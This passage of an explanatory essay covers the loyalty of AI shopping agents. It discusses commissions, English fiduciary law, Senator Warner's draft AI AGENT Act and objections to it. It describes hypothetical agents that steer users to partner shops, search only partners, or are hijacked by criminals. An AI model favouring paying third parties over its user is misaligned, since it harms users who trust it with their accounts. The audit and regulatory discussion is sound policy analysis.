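A commission alone doesn't prove that an agent was disloyal. If a user needs a keyboard by Friday and only the shop paying the commission can deliver in time, that shop is the right choice anyway. What matters is whether the commission changed the agent's choice. An auditor could test this by running thousands of identical requests with commissions switched on and off, then comparing the prices. This would miss a preference the model had already learned in training, so the auditor would also need an independent list of the offers available at the time. The list would also expose favouritism in the search itself, where the agent checks only partner shops and never finds offers from others.

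The law on human agents is a partial model for AI agents. In English law, someone who undertakes to act for another person in a relationship of trust is a fiduciary. A fiduciary must not profit secretly from the position and normally has to hand over any hidden commission. Ordinary sellers do not owe these duties. In August 2025 the UK Supreme Court held that car dealers who took commission from lenders were not their customers' fiduciaries, because the dealers were plainly pursuing their own sales. One customer still won under consumer credit law, partly because the undisclosed commission was so large.

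Compared with a car dealer, a company that offers a "personal" assistant looks more like someone who has agreed to act for the user. That argument is untested in court. The Consumer Duty doesn't settle the question, because the FCA states in its guidance that the duty creates no fiduciary relationship where none existed before.

### Senator Warner's draft AI AGENT Act

Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, has proposed a duty of loyalty in American law. On 29 June 2026 he released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act, which is separate from the Accountability Act that Hawley and Murphy announced in October. The draft is not binding, and according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, he wanted comments before formally introducing it.

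According to a summary of the draft, an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) lists the main duties. An agent would have to protect the user's data, record its actions in real time and make those records available to her. It could not pass its authority to another agent without her express permission, which she could withdraw. Nor could it benefit itself at her expense, cause her reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against her directions or reasonable expectations. On this wording, the £52 keyboard purchase would be a clear breach.

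Providers would have to register their agents with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) before the agents could represent anyone. Independent bodies could certify that an agent meets the duties. If a certified provider faced a legal claim, the court would presume that it had complied unless the other side proved otherwise. This gives providers a reason to seek certification. But providers hold most of the evidence the other side would need, and if the builder replaces the model in March, a certificate issued in January is weak evidence that the agent still complies.

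The draft would also give users a right to use their own agent. Online platforms with at least 50 million American customers or subscribers would have to maintain an interface that lets independent agents act for users on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. An Amazon customer could use an agent of her choice instead of Alexa. If she did use Alexa, it would have to serve her interests and not Amazon's.

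Goodman compares the right to choose an agent with a 1968 decision that made American telephone companies let customers attach their own equipment to the network. Choice can help keep agents loyal, because a user can replace an agent that favours certain shops. But she can only do so if she notices, so the draft combines the right to choose with duties on the agents themselves.

### Objections to the draft

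A person's interests are hard to specify. She may want the cheapest keyboard today and regret the choice six months later. If she tells her agent to take out an expensive loan, following her directions conflicts with avoiding foreseeable harm. Goodman adds that even providers who want to keep an agent faithful may be unable to do so, or to verify that it has stayed faithful.

This is a serious objection to making builders guarantee the best result, but a weaker one to banning conflicts of interest. Anyone can see that two identical keyboards have different prices without a theory of the user's welfare, and the builder's accounts will show who paid the builder. Similarly, the law mostly forbids human fiduciaries to profit from a position of trust without consent, and courts rarely examine whether they found the best possible deal.

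Registration could also entrench large firms. If certification cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure), a builder with ten million users would pay five cents per user, while one with 10,000 users would pay $50. A free program such as OpenClaw may have no company to pay for certification. Registration could therefore exclude the independent agents that the draft is meant to encourage. Lower fees for small providers would help, but if the registry admitted anyone, registration would be poor evidence that an agent was trustworthy.

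Open access also creates a security risk. A criminal might register an agent that looks legitimate, or hijack a genuine one that has access to a user's accounts on several platforms. A shop that must admit outside agents can't protect itself by banning them all, as Amazon did with Muse.

An official interface could still be safer than letting unidentified agents click through a shop's pages. The draft defines the agents it covers as expressly authorised, limited in scope and revocable. A shop that can identify each agent could block a hijacked one without blocking the rest. Much would depend on who decides whether a refusal of access is a genuine security measure. A platform with its own shopping agent has a motive to treat rival agents as security risks, and Goodman notes that the EU has had difficulty enforcing similar access rules against Meta and Apple under its Digital Markets Act.
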